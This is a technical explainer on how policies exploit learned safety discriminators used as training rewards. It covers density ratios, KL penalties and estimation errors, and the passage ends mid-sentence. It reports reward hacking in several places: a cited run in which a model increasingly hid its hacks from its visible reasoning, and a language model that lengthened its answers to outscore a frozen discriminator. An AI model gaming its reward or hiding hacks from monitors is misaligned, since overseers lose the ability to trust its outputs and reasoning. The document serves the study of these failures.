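# Why Learned Safety Discriminators Are Exploited by the Policies They Supervise

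## What is a learned safety discriminator?

A learned safety discriminator is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort conduct into acceptable and unacceptable. Developers use its score as a reward or penalty when training an AI system. They do this because nobody can write a rule that identifies unsafe conduct in every case, and people cannot judge every output of a long training run. But the AI system learns whatever improves its score, and the score can improve while the system's conduct stays the same or gets worse.

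Google reported a recent case in which a training signal diverged from the model's underlying conduct. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent. Meanwhile, the features of solutions associated with reward hacking (collecting reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task) rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Google does not specify in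 the quoted passage whether the pressure came from a learned classifier or a hand-written rule, so the case is evidence about training signals in general and applies to discriminators only by analogy.

### Policy, reward and classifier

The policy is the system being trained. Given a situation, it assigns a probability to each possible next action, such as a fragment of text for a language model or an arm movement for a robot controller. These probabilities depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes. A reward is a number assigned to an output or action. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that change the parameters so that the policy receives more reward.

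Reinforcement learning needs so many attempts that it is impractical for a person to supply every reward by hand, as Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. They also observe that people often find it easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to write a program that does so. Developers therefore collect a limited number of judged examples, train a classifier on them, and use its score in place of the missing judgments.

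The classifier takes an output and returns a number D between 0 and 1, where 1 means "acceptable". The loss on each training example is −ln D if its label is 1 and −ln(1 − D) if its label is 0. For an example with label 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the average loss. This loss depends only on the scores and labels, so the classifier may learn a different feature from the one the developers had in mind. For example, if all the acceptable examples are short and all the unacceptable ones are long, it can reduce the loss by using length alone.

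### One pass through the training loop

First, the policy samples a batch of outputs from its current probabilities, so the discriminator receives a different mix of outputs each time the policy changes.

Next the discriminator scores the batch, and a formula turns each score D into a reward. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, uses −ln(1 − D), which grows as D approaches 1. In Santana's example, the policy's behaviour starts with a score of 0.3, which gives a reward of 0.36. Singh and colleagues instead use log D, which also increases with the score.

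Reinforcement learning then changes the policy. In the simplest version the parameters θ move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\,\big]$$

where y is an output, π_θ(y) the probability that the policy gives it, and r(y) its reward. The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make y more probable, and the reward sets how strongly that change counts. Developers usually subtract an average reward first, so that outputs above the average gain probability and outputs below it lose some. The only thing the update takes from the discriminator is a number. A harmless answer with a score of 0.7 and a harmful one with a score of 0.7 get the same push.

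After the update, Santana's policy behaves in a way that scores 0.7, for a reward of 1.20. Developers can now update the policy again with the same discriminator, or they can first refit the discriminator by training it further on the policy's latest outputs. In Santana's example, they refit it, and the score of the new behaviour drops from 0.7 to 0.5 and the reward from 1.20 to 0.69. The behaviour is the same, so the drop comes from the change in the discriminator. Scores from different stages of such a run are therefore not on one scale, and a rising or falling curve of discriminator scores is poor evidence of whether the policy's behaviour is getting better or worse.

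### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation is a rise in the discriminator's score without a matching rise in independently measured safety or quality. Singh and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for cases where the policy reaches states unlike the classifier's training examples and the classifier wrongly labels them successful. This is probably the most common mechanism, but the broader definition also covers a classifier that learned the wrong feature from familiar examples. Under either definition, identifying exploitation requires a measurement from outside the training loop, because the discriminator's score can rise both when a policy becomes safer and when it finds an error in the classifier.

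A policy can exploit a classifier without any cunning. If sampling happens to produce an output that the classifier scores too high, the update makes that output more probable, the next batch contains more like it, and the effect compounds. Scoring a good output too low does limited harm because the policy drifts away from it, but scoring a bad output too high moves the policy towards the error. Singh and colleagues accordingly trace exploitation to these false positives.

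*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to play chords under a live melody. Its reward came from learned models that judged how well the chords fitted. Under that reward alone, the policy settled on repeating a few simple chords, which were harmonically sound and scored well but made dull accompaniment.

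### The GAN game

Refitting the discriminator on the policy's outputs gives the loop the structure of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way to generate realistic data such as images. A GAN has two parts. The generator turns random noise into samples. The discriminator receives a mixture of real data and generated samples and estimates the probability that each item is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side improving under pressure from the other. Formally, both parts act on one quantity:

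$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

Training the discriminator pushes V up, and training the generator pushes it down. The algorithm alternates between some number of discriminator updates and one generator update. Goodfellow and colleagues used one of each, which requires the least computation.

They also proved that if both parts can represent any function, and the discriminator is always the best possible one for the current generator, the game has a unique solution in which the generator's samples follow exactly the distribution of the real data. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every input, since no feature distinguishes the two sources, and V equals log ½ + log ½, or −log 4. In a GAN, a discriminator that can only guess is a sign of success, because the designers wanted the generator to copy the data distribution.

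### From images to conduct

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the game to behaviour instead of images. The aim was to learn a task from an expert's recorded demonstrations, without a reward or further input from the expert. The obvious method, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. It tends to need a lot of data, because small mistakes lead the policy into situations the expert never visited, where it makes larger mistakes.

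Ho and Ermon compared whole patterns of behaviour instead. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it meets each situation s and takes each action a there, with later steps counting for less. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure has reproduced the expert's conduct. To bring the two together, they trained a discriminator to tell the expert's situation-action pairs from the learner's. Ho and Ermon let a high D mean "learner", but most later implementations, as Santana notes, use 1 for the expert. In that later convention the discriminator maximises, and the policy minimises,

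$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

The first two terms are the GAN objective. The last term rewards variety in the policy's choices, with H measuring how spread out they are. Ho and Ermon set the term's weight λ to zero on all but one task. Each round of their algorithm runs the policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and then takes one reinforcement learning step on the policy, limiting how far the policy can move in that step.

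The policy is trained with reinforcement learning because a GAN's method of updating its generator doesn't work for a language model. An image generator is a smooth function, so the gradient gives the effect of a small change in its parameters on the picture and hence on the score. A language model picks discrete pieces of text at random. Wu and colleagues note that in sequence models generally, the gradient cannot pass back through this sampling, so the policy has to learn from the scores of whole attempts.

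The method did well on nine simulated control tasks. On a task where a humanoid figure had to run, the method matched the expert at every size of demonstration set, while behavioural cloning never got past 60% of the expert's performance. On Reacher, a simulated reaching task, cloning needed less data. Ho and Ermon could verify these results because every task came with a true cost function, which they used to create the expert and grade the imitator but withheld from the imitator itself. Safety training has no such function, which is why people train discriminators for it.

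| | GAN | Adversarial imitation | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| System in training | Generator of samples | Policy choosing actions | Policy producing text or actions |
| Reference data | Real images or other data | Expert demonstrations | Examples of acceptable conduct |
| Label on a new output | "Generated" | "Learner" | "Policy", or a verdict of safe or unsafe |
| Route of the signal | Gradient through the discriminator | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
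| Goal | Match the data | Match the expert | Behave safely |

### Source labels and safety labels

The row on labels does not distinguish between two kinds of label, and the choice between them determines what a refitted discriminator learns. A source label records whether an output came from the reference data or the policy. A safety label records whether a person or some other judge considers the output safe. GANs and adversarial imitation use source labels. So do Wu and colleagues, who added a discriminator to their music system, with sequences from the dataset as positive examples and sequences from the policy as negative ones.

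Suppose a developer has 1,000 safe reference answers and draws 1,000 answers from the policy, of which 700 are safe and 300 are harmful. Labelling the answers by safety gives 1,700 positive examples and 300 negative ones. Labelling them by source gives 1,000 of each, because the policy's 700 safe answers count as negatives. A classifier trained on the source labels learns to recognise the policy's answers, and it learns to recognise harm only to the extent that harm helps distinguish those answers from the reference answers.

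How well the discriminator separates harmful answers from safe ones depends on what else differs between the reference answers and the policy's answers. If harm is the only difference, an optimal discriminator scores each kind of answer by the fraction of such answers that come from the reference data. Harmful answers score 0 and safe answers score about 0.59, because 1,000 of the 1,700 safe answers are reference answers, so the scores are a useful signal. But if the policy also opens every answer with a stock phrase that the reference answers lack, the phrase is enough to identify the policy, and all 1,000 of its answers score 0, whether harmful or safe. If the policy then drops the phrase, it exploits the discriminator by the definition above, because its scores rise until the next refit while 300 of every 1,000 answers are still harmful.

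Source labels are free and cover every output, because the developer always knows which outputs came from the policy. In principle, repeated refitting removes superficial differences one by one until harm is among those left. Fresh safety judgments are scarcer. Singh and colleagues, who had a person label selected outcomes as success or failure, asked for 25 to 75 labels per run on real robots and calculated that such queries cover barely 0.1% of the data. They ended up combining these labels with source labels. Safety labels also reproduce their judge's mistakes, which source labels avoid.

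### When a fooled discriminator means success

GAN training succeeds when a source-labelled discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's outputs from the reference data. In safety training, the same outcome is good only if the reference data are safe and the policy's outputs actually match them.

If 2% of the supposedly acceptable examples in the reference data are harmful, a policy that plays the game optimally produces harmful outputs 2% of the time. A policy that left out the harmful 2% would do less well, because the only optimum is an exact match with the reference data, as Goodfellow and colleagues proved. Source labels therefore penalise every departure from the reference data, including improvements.

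A discriminator can output 1/2 for everything because the two distributions are identical, or because it is too weak to tell them apart, as a classifier that ignored its input would be. The proof rules out the second case by assuming an optimal discriminator with unlimited capacity, but no real discriminator meets that assumption. A discriminator can also miss differences because its designers withhold part of the input. Wu and colleagues show theirs only the chords, without the melody, so that it will carry over to new tunes. Natural-sounding chords that clash with the tune can therefore pass, and a separate reward has to catch them. A safety discriminator that read answers without the questions would have a similar problem. A list of lethal drug doses may be a proper reply to a pharmacist and a dangerous one to somebody in crisis, but the discriminator would give both the same score.

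## What does a perfectly trained discriminator measure?

A perfectly trained discriminator can represent any function, has unlimited examples to learn from, and reaches the exact optimum in training. Many failures of real discriminators come from falling short of this ideal. But some forms of exploitation would remain even without these shortcomings, because of what the score measures.

### The optimal score

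Take a single output y, and let p(y) be its probability in the reference data and q(y) its probability under the current policy. Developers train a source-labelled discriminator on equal numbers of examples from each. The part of the GAN objective that depends on the score of y is then

$$p(y)\log D(y) + q(y)\log(1-D(y))$$

A discriminator that can represent any function can choose D(y) separately for every output, so it maximises the whole objective by maximising this expression for each y. The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which equals zero at

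$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula for the optimal discriminator. *Classification Diffusion Models* (Yadin, Elata and Michaeli, 2024) reaches the same relation between p and q through Bayes' rule. If a coin flip decides which source supplies an output, D*(y) is the probability that output y came from the reference data. Setting p = 1 and q = 0.7 in the formula gives the score of 0.59 for safe answers in the earlier example.

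The logit, log of D/(1 − D), has an even simpler form, because the denominators cancel:

$$\log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)} = \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

An output four times as common in the reference data as in the policy's outputs has a logit of log 4, or 1.39, and an output equally common in both has a logit of 0. If the training batches contain twice as many reference examples as policy examples, every logit rises by log 2 and the ranking stays the same.

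The identity lets us use a classifier to estimate a density ratio. Nobody can write down the probability that a person would write a particular essay, but a classifier can be trained from samples alone. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the identity to train text generators. *DexDICE* (2026), a method for learning from recorded behaviour, trains one discriminator on high-performing examples and another on safe examples, each against the same third dataset. It then converts both scores into ratios with D/(1 − D).

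### Learning from pairs

Discriminators for language models often learn from pairs of responses instead of single ones. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" that supplies text but not probabilities. For each prompt, the discriminator receives one response from each model and learns to give the teacher's response the higher score. The loss is −log σ(r(teacher's response) − r(student's response)), where r is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability. This loss is based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

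The optimum is again a density ratio. Consider two possible responses, i and j. The teacher produces i while the student produces j with probability p(i)q(j), and the opposite happens with probability p(j)q(i). Choosing the score difference between i and j is therefore the same problem as choosing D above, with these two products as the weights, and the best difference is

$$r(i)-r(j) = \log\frac{p(i)\,q(j)}{p(j)\,q(i)} = \log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)} - \log\frac{p(j)}{q(j)}$$

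Setting r(y) = log(p(y)/q(y)) + c satisfies this condition for every pair. The constant c can differ between prompts, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show which response is more typical of the teacher. This doesn't harm training, because the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ma and colleagues use subtracts the average score of the responses to the same prompt.

### Resemblance relative to the current policy

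Neither formula contains a term for safety. With source labels, the score measures how much more typical an output is of the reference data than of the policy at the last refit, and it changes whenever the policy does.

Take again reference data in which 2% of the answers are harmful, and suppose for simplicity that all the harmful answers are identical and so are all the safe ones. A perfect discriminator, refit at three different stages of the policy's training, gives these scores:

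| Harmful share of the policy's answers | D* for the harmful answer | Logit for the harmful answer | D* for the safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.06 | −2.71 | 0.58 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.495 |

The harmful answer is the same in every row. The discriminator penalises it when the policy produces it too often. Once the policy has almost stopped producing it, the answer is twenty times as common in the reference data as in the policy's outputs, and its score rises to 0.95. This score is correct as a prediction of the source label, since nearly every copy in a balanced batch comes from the reference data. A freshly refit discriminator can therefore misrank behaviour that the policy has abandoned. If developers mix older outputs into the training batches, q becomes the distribution of that mixture, which changes the scores again.

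At 2%, the policy matches the reference data and every output scores 1/2. A constant reward gives the policy no direction, because raising the probability of one output means lowering that of others, and with equal rewards these effects cancel on average. PARED, the method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), rewards a language model for answers that a discriminator cannot tell from a stronger model's demonstrations. Its signal therefore weakens as the policy approaches the demonstrations, which the paper lists as a limitation. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal track the discriminator by its AUC, the probability that a random demonstration outscores a random policy response, where 0.5 is chance. In one run with refitting, the AUC fell from 0.831 to 0.684 as the policy's answers came to resemble the demonstrations.

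Training a policy also requires the discriminator to rank outputs from a single source, which is a different task from telling two sources apart. Wiliński and colleagues trained one discriminator on answers for adults and another on answers for children, and these reached AUCs of 0.833 and 0.910 on new examples. They then used the discriminators to pick the best of 16 answers from a single model. A separate language model acting as judge preferred the pick to a random alternative in 58.2% of the comparisons it decided, a modest gain for such accurate classifiers. The researchers suspect that the 16 candidates were too alike for selection to help much.

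Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to repair faulty Python programs, using as its only reward a discriminator's judgement of how closely its repairs resembled human ones. The model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its repairs did not become more accurate. A perfect discriminator would also have penalised incorrect repairs, to the extent that the human repairs were more often correct than the model's. Theirs evidently learned to judge the size of an edit more easily than its correctness.

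The discriminator's input further limits what its score measures. PARED's discriminator receives eight numbers for each answer: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and the length. With unlimited capacity, it would measure only the density ratio of these eight numbers. The actual discriminator is a simple formula built from the numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. Wiliński and colleagues prove that its optimal output is 1/2 for every answer exactly when the averages of all these quantities agree between the two sources. A policy could meet that condition with answers that differ from the demonstrations in any respect the averages don't capture.

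### Why refitting the logit acts as a KL penalty

The KL divergence from the policy to the reference data is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

The divergence KL(q‖p) is zero when the policy's distribution q matches p and positive otherwise. A perfect discriminator's logit is log(p/q), so its average over the policy's outputs is exactly −KL(q‖p). Training a policy on the logit does not necessarily reduce this divergence, because developers hold the discriminator fixed during a policy update, while the true ratio changes as soon as q does.

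A derivation in Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, closes this gap. Let q₀ be the policy at the last refit, so that the fixed logit is log(p/q₀). For any later policy q,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q_0(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

The last term measures how far the policy has moved since the refit. Its minimum is zero, at q = q₀, so its slope there is also zero. A very small step from q₀ that raises the fixed logit therefore also lowers KL(q‖p). If developers refit the discriminator perfectly after every such step, the policy keeps reducing that divergence.

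*An Alternative Update Rule for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) proposed the logit as a training signal for GANs on these grounds, and *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution* (2016) used it to sharpen low-resolution pictures. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) derived the same result for policies that imitate an expert. This result holds only for an ordinary discriminator. AIRL, a popular imitation algorithm, also uses the logit as its reward but builds the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator, and *f-IRL* (2020) shows that AIRL therefore does not minimise this divergence.

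Other rewards built from the same D train the policy to reduce other measures of distance. Several of these involve the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric measure that averages the KL divergence of each distribution from an equal mixture of the two.

| Reward | In terms of the ratio r = p/q | What small, perfectly refit steps reduce |
|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D), the logit | log r | KL(policy‖reference) |
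| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + r) | JSD |
| log D | log r − log(1 + r) | KL(policy‖reference) − 2 JSD |

Arjovsky and Bottou derived the last row and pointed out that the JSD in it has a minus sign, which is odd because it means part of the reward pushes the two distributions apart. All three rewards rise with D, so they rank outputs identically and differ only in how much they increase for a given improvement.

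The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Arjovsky and Bottou explain that KL(policy‖reference) heavily penalises outputs that are very unlikely under the reference data, but only lightly penalises omissions. The divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, for a policy that drops half of the reference behaviour and keeps the rest in proportion, but it is infinite for a policy that gives any probability to an output the reference never contains. This direction is better for safety than the reverse, provided that harmful outputs are absent from the reference.

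### How task reward buys harmful outputs

Developers rarely want a policy that only imitates. They usually add a task reward R(y), for example for solving a problem or pleasing a user, and give the logit a weight w. With perfect refitting, the policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(y)] - w\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

At the optimum, R(y) + w log(p(y)/q(y)) must have the same value for every output, since otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from an output with a low total to one with a high total. Solving for q gives

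$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{R(y)/w}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it by rewriting the objective as w log Z − w KL(q‖q*), which is largest exactly when q = q*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayesian updating, with p as the prior belief and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. In their setting, p is the language model before fine-tuning, and developers can compute its probabilities directly. A discriminator makes the same penalty available when the reference is only a collection of examples. The origin of the task reward makes no difference to the result, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states it for both human preferences and automatic checks of correctness.

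The formula multiplies an output's reference odds by a factor that grows exponentially with its task reward. Suppose a harmful output has odds of one in a million in the reference data, w is 1, and all other outputs have equal task rewards. If the harmful output's task reward is 10 higher than theirs, its odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the policy produces it about 2% of the time. If its task reward is 14 higher, the factor is about 1.2 million and the policy produces it about 55% of the time.

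The discriminator makes no mistake in this example. When the harmful output has a 2% share, its D is about 0.00005, so the discriminator correctly classifies it as almost certainly from the policy. Its logit is 10 below that of the other outputs, but its task reward is 10 higher. The penalty and the extra reward cancel exactly, so making the output more or less likely would not improve the policy's objective. The overall KL divergence would not look alarming either. It is only 0.19 nats, even though the harmful output has become more than 20,000 times as likely, because it is an average over all outputs and most of them are ordinary.

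The harmful output reaches even odds when its advantage in task reward is 13.8w, so doubling the weight w doubles the advantage required. But the penalty depends only on how rare an output is in the reference data, so an excellent and perfectly safe answer that is just as rare receives the same penalty. A weight high enough to suppress harm therefore also suppresses equally rare improvements.

If an output's reference probability is exactly zero, no finite task reward can raise it. But a finite set of examples cannot establish that the probability is zero, and a real classifier gives a finite score to an output it has never seen. Korbak and colleagues discuss an alternative target that gives forbidden outputs zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others. Someone must then specify which outputs are forbidden, because source labels do not contain that information.

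Damani and colleagues multiply the two rewards instead, so a repair earns D if it passes its tests and nothing if it fails. The product cannot exceed D, so success at the task cannot compensate for a D near zero. In their experiment on faulty programs, this raised the share of correct repairs from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits about as small as human ones. A model trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite the programs from scratch. The product still rewards any harmful output that succeeds at the task and looks like the reference data.

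### A perfect ratio that stays fixed

The conclusions of the last two sections depend on continually refitting the discriminator. If developers measure the density ratio perfectly once and then train the policy against that fixed score, the policy overshoots the reference.

In a pair of distributions from Ma and colleagues, the reference produces output A 80% of the time and output B 20% of the time, while the policy does the reverse. The logits are log 4 for A and −log 4 for B, so A scores log 16, or 2.77, above B. At first this difference pushes the policy towards the reference. But A still scores higher than B when the policy reaches 80%, so every further shift towards A raises the average score. With unlimited optimisation the policy ends up producing A every time, which gives an average logit of 1.39, compared with 0.83 for an exact match with the reference.

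The identity from Arjovsky and Bottou's derivation explains the difference. Its last term, KL(q‖q₀), is negligible for a small step but grows as the policy moves, and it has a plus sign in the fixed score. The score therefore rewards the policy for moving away from its earlier distribution, q₀, as well as for approaching the reference. Korbak and colleagues point out more generally that maximising any fixed reward without a KL penalty puts all probability on the top-scoring output, or on several if they tie.

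The last row of the earlier table shows a more dangerous case than losing 20% of the reference behaviour. The harmful answer makes up 2% of the reference data and 0.1% of the policy's outputs, so its logit is 3.00, while the safe answer's is about −0.02. If developers freeze this discriminator and optimise the policy against it without limit, the policy gives the harmful answer every time, even though every score in the example is exactly right for the policy on which they fitted the discriminator.

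A KL penalty towards the starting policy can limit the overshoot. With a penalty weight of β, the optimal policy's probabilities are proportional to q₀(p/q₀)^(1/β). In the example with A and B, β = 1 recovers the reference exactly, with A at 80%. At β = 2, A reaches only 50%, and at β = 0.5 it reaches 98.5%. So training against a frozen perfect ratio recovers the reference at only one penalty weight, and that weight is 1 only if developers use the unscaled logit as the reward.

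Wiliński and colleagues observed a similar overshoot in practice. They froze PARED's discriminator and used it to train a language model that had already learned from the demonstrations. The discriminator gave higher scores to longer answers, and the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (fragments of text about the size of a short word), although the demonstrations averaged only 532. AUC fell to 0.076, so the policy's answers outscored the demonstrations more than nine times in ten. This training was exploitation by the definition used here, since the share of decided comparisons in which a separate judge preferred the model to its original version fell from 79.0% to 58.1%.

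This discriminator was far from perfect, and errors in estimating the ratio probably account for much of the damage. But even a perfect discriminator can have an AUC below one half. In the example with A and B, a policy that always produces A gets the same score as the reference 80% of the time and a higher score 20% of the time, which gives an AUC of 0.4.

### What changes with safety labels

The result that Yadin and colleagues use for source labels holds for any labels: the classifier with the lowest possible loss outputs the probability of each label, given the input. If the labels are verdicts of "safe" and "unsafe", the optimal score is

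$$D^*(y) = P(\text{safe}\mid y)$$

When the policy produces an output more often, a discriminator trained on source labels scores that output lower, because each new copy is another negative example. With safety labels, the score doesn't change, because the new copies get the same mixture of verdicts as the old ones. An answer that nine out of ten judges would call safe scores 0.9 however often the policy produces it. If the judges agreed, the harmful answer in the table would score 0 in all three rows, and a safe answer unlike anything in the reference data would score 1.

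The score from a discriminator perfectly trained on safety labels therefore has a fixed meaning and does not become constant as the policy improves. Optimising it without limit still narrows the policy to the highest-scoring outputs, though those outputs would be safe. Korbak and colleagues note that this narrowing would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly.

A policy can still trade safety for task reward if developers add the discriminator's probability that an output is safe, multiplied by a weight w, to the task reward. The probability lies between 0 and 1, so a certainly safe output scores only w more on this term than a certainly harmful one. A harmful output therefore gets a higher total than every safe output if its task reward exceeds theirs by more than w. Using the natural logarithm of the probability is a stricter penalty. An output with a one-in-a-million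 chance of being safe loses 13.8w, and the loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

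## Why does a fixed discriminator fail as the policy changes?

In practice, a discriminator estimates the density ratio from finite samples of reference data and policy outputs, and its estimate is least accurate where the two rarely overlap. Freezing the discriminator makes this worse, because training then moves the policy towards outputs that appeared in neither sample.

### Estimating a ratio from samples

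Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that the fitted logit usually estimates log(p/q) well when the KL divergence between the sources is below about 20 nats, but is often badly wrong when the divergence is larger. They call a gap this large a density chasm. When two sources barely overlap, many classifiers separate the samples almost perfectly. These classifiers all have near-zero loss, so the loss hardly distinguishes a good estimate of the ratio from a bad one.

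Rhodes and colleagues isolated the cause with a toy problem. They took two Gaussians (bell curves), a very narrow one with a standard deviation of one millionth and a broad one with a standard deviation of 1. Their classifier had a single adjustable parameter and could express the true ratio exactly, and they found the best value by grid search, so neither a wrong model nor poor training could explain an error. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the truth. Over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. The estimate failed even though the divergence from the narrow Gaussian to the broad one is only 13.3 nats, so the figure of 20 is a rule of thumb and not a safe limit.

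The divergence between two distributions over long answers can easily exceed 20 nats, because it is the sum of the average divergences at each token. A difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 25 nats over 500 tokens.

### Two Gaussians at m and −m

Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, give an example in which the failure can be worked out by hand. Let p be a Gaussian centred at m and q a Gaussian centred at −m, both with a standard deviation of 1. The log of their ratio is

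$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{(x+m)^2-(x-m)^2}{2} = 2mx$$

The correct logit is therefore a straight line through zero with slope 2m. Suppose the classifier's logit is wx and training only has to find w. A sample x from p adds log(1 + e^(−wx)) to the loss, and a sample x from q adds log(1 + e^(wx)). If every sample from p is positive and every sample from q is negative, each term shrinks as w grows, so no finite w minimizes the loss and training drives w towards infinity. A single sample on the wrong side of zero prevents this, because its loss grows with w.

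Choi and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to get such a stray grows exponentially in m². The KL divergence here is 2m², which makes the example easy to compare with the 20-nat rule:

| m | True slope | KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed to expect one stray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 741 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 3.5 million |
| 6 | 12 | 72 | 1 billion |

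With 10,000 samples from each source, m = 3 gives about 27 strays, enough for a reasonable estimate. At m = 5, there is a 99.4% chance of seeing no strays.

In practice training stops, so the slope stays finite, but its value depends on how long training ran and not on the ratio. A slope three times too steep triples every logit. If developers add the logit to a task reward, this is equivalent to tripling the logit's weight, so they no longer know how strong a penalty they have set. In one dimension the outputs are still ranked correctly, but a text classifier that relies on the wrong feature will get both the scale and the ranking wrong.

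### Better estimators and the shift that remains

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy, telescoping, replaces one difficult estimate with several easier ones. They create intermediate datasets, for instance by blending each sample from p with a sample from q in gradually changing proportions, and train a classifier on each neighbouring pair. With intermediate distributions m₁ to m_K, the overall ratio is

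$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{p}{m_1}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_2}\cdots\frac{m_K}{q}$$

Neighbouring distributions are hard to tell apart, so each classifier has to learn the ratio between them properly. The method gave accurate estimates of KL divergences above 30 nats.

However, each classifier trains only on its own pair of datasets, while the product requires all of them to be right about the same output. Rhodes and colleagues noted this mismatch but did not find that it hurt their results. Srivastava, Han and colleagues found a case where it does in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023). They placed three intermediate distributions between two narrow Gaussians centred at −1 and 1. All four classifiers were accurate on their own training distributions but not on samples from the two original Gaussians, and the product was wrong too.

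Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to sort samples from p, q and the auxiliary distributions into separate classes. The difference between its raw scores for p and q estimates log(p/q). If the auxiliary distributions overlap with both p and q, the training data cover the region in between, and the whole classifier trains on all of it. In their example, one broad auxiliary distribution was enough to fix the estimate. They also tried Choi and colleagues' proposal, which passes samples from p and q through an invertible transformation before classifying them, and found that it didn't work well. An invertible transformation cannot make two distributions less distinguishable. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) replaces the chain of datasets with a continuous path. Its method trains several times faster than an earlier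 continuous method and comes with bounds on the error.

These methods help with the gap present when developers fit the discriminator. A frozen discriminator must also score outputs from later policies, which supplied none of its training data. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) points out that simple neural networks extrapolate linearly beyond their data, so a score that rises with length among short answers will keep rising for very long ones. The paper favors the ratio of p to an equal mixture of p and q. This ratio equals 2D and cannot exceed 2, which limits how large extrapolation errors can become.

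Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, study the average of a log-ratio under a third distribution. This is exactly what a policy's average score is when the reward is a frozen logit: the ratio compares the reference data with the old policy, and the average runs over the new one. They prove that even somebody who knows the ratio perfectly cannot guarantee a tight estimate of this average from N outputs of the new policy. For an interval that must be valid whatever the new policy is, the width is very likely to be at least

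$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{reference}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) - 2\log N$$

If the two divergences add up to 60 nats, 10,000 outputs leave an interval at least 41.6 nats wide, and a million outputs only reduce this minimum to 32.4. This result limits what can be guaranteed, so a particular estimate may still be close. It applies to every method, including telescoping, because intermediate datasets change how the classifier trains without changing where developers evaluate it. Amalanshu and colleagues improved several estimators by adding samples from the third distribution to the training data, but for a safety discriminator those samples would have to come from a policy that doesn't exist yet.

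### How optimisation selects upward errors

Estimation errors would matter less if the policy met them at random. Let q₀ be the policy at the time developers froze the discriminator and q the policy now. Let e(y) be the error in the score of output y, and let w(y) = q(y)/q₀(y) be the factor by which training has changed that output's probability. Then the average error has changed by

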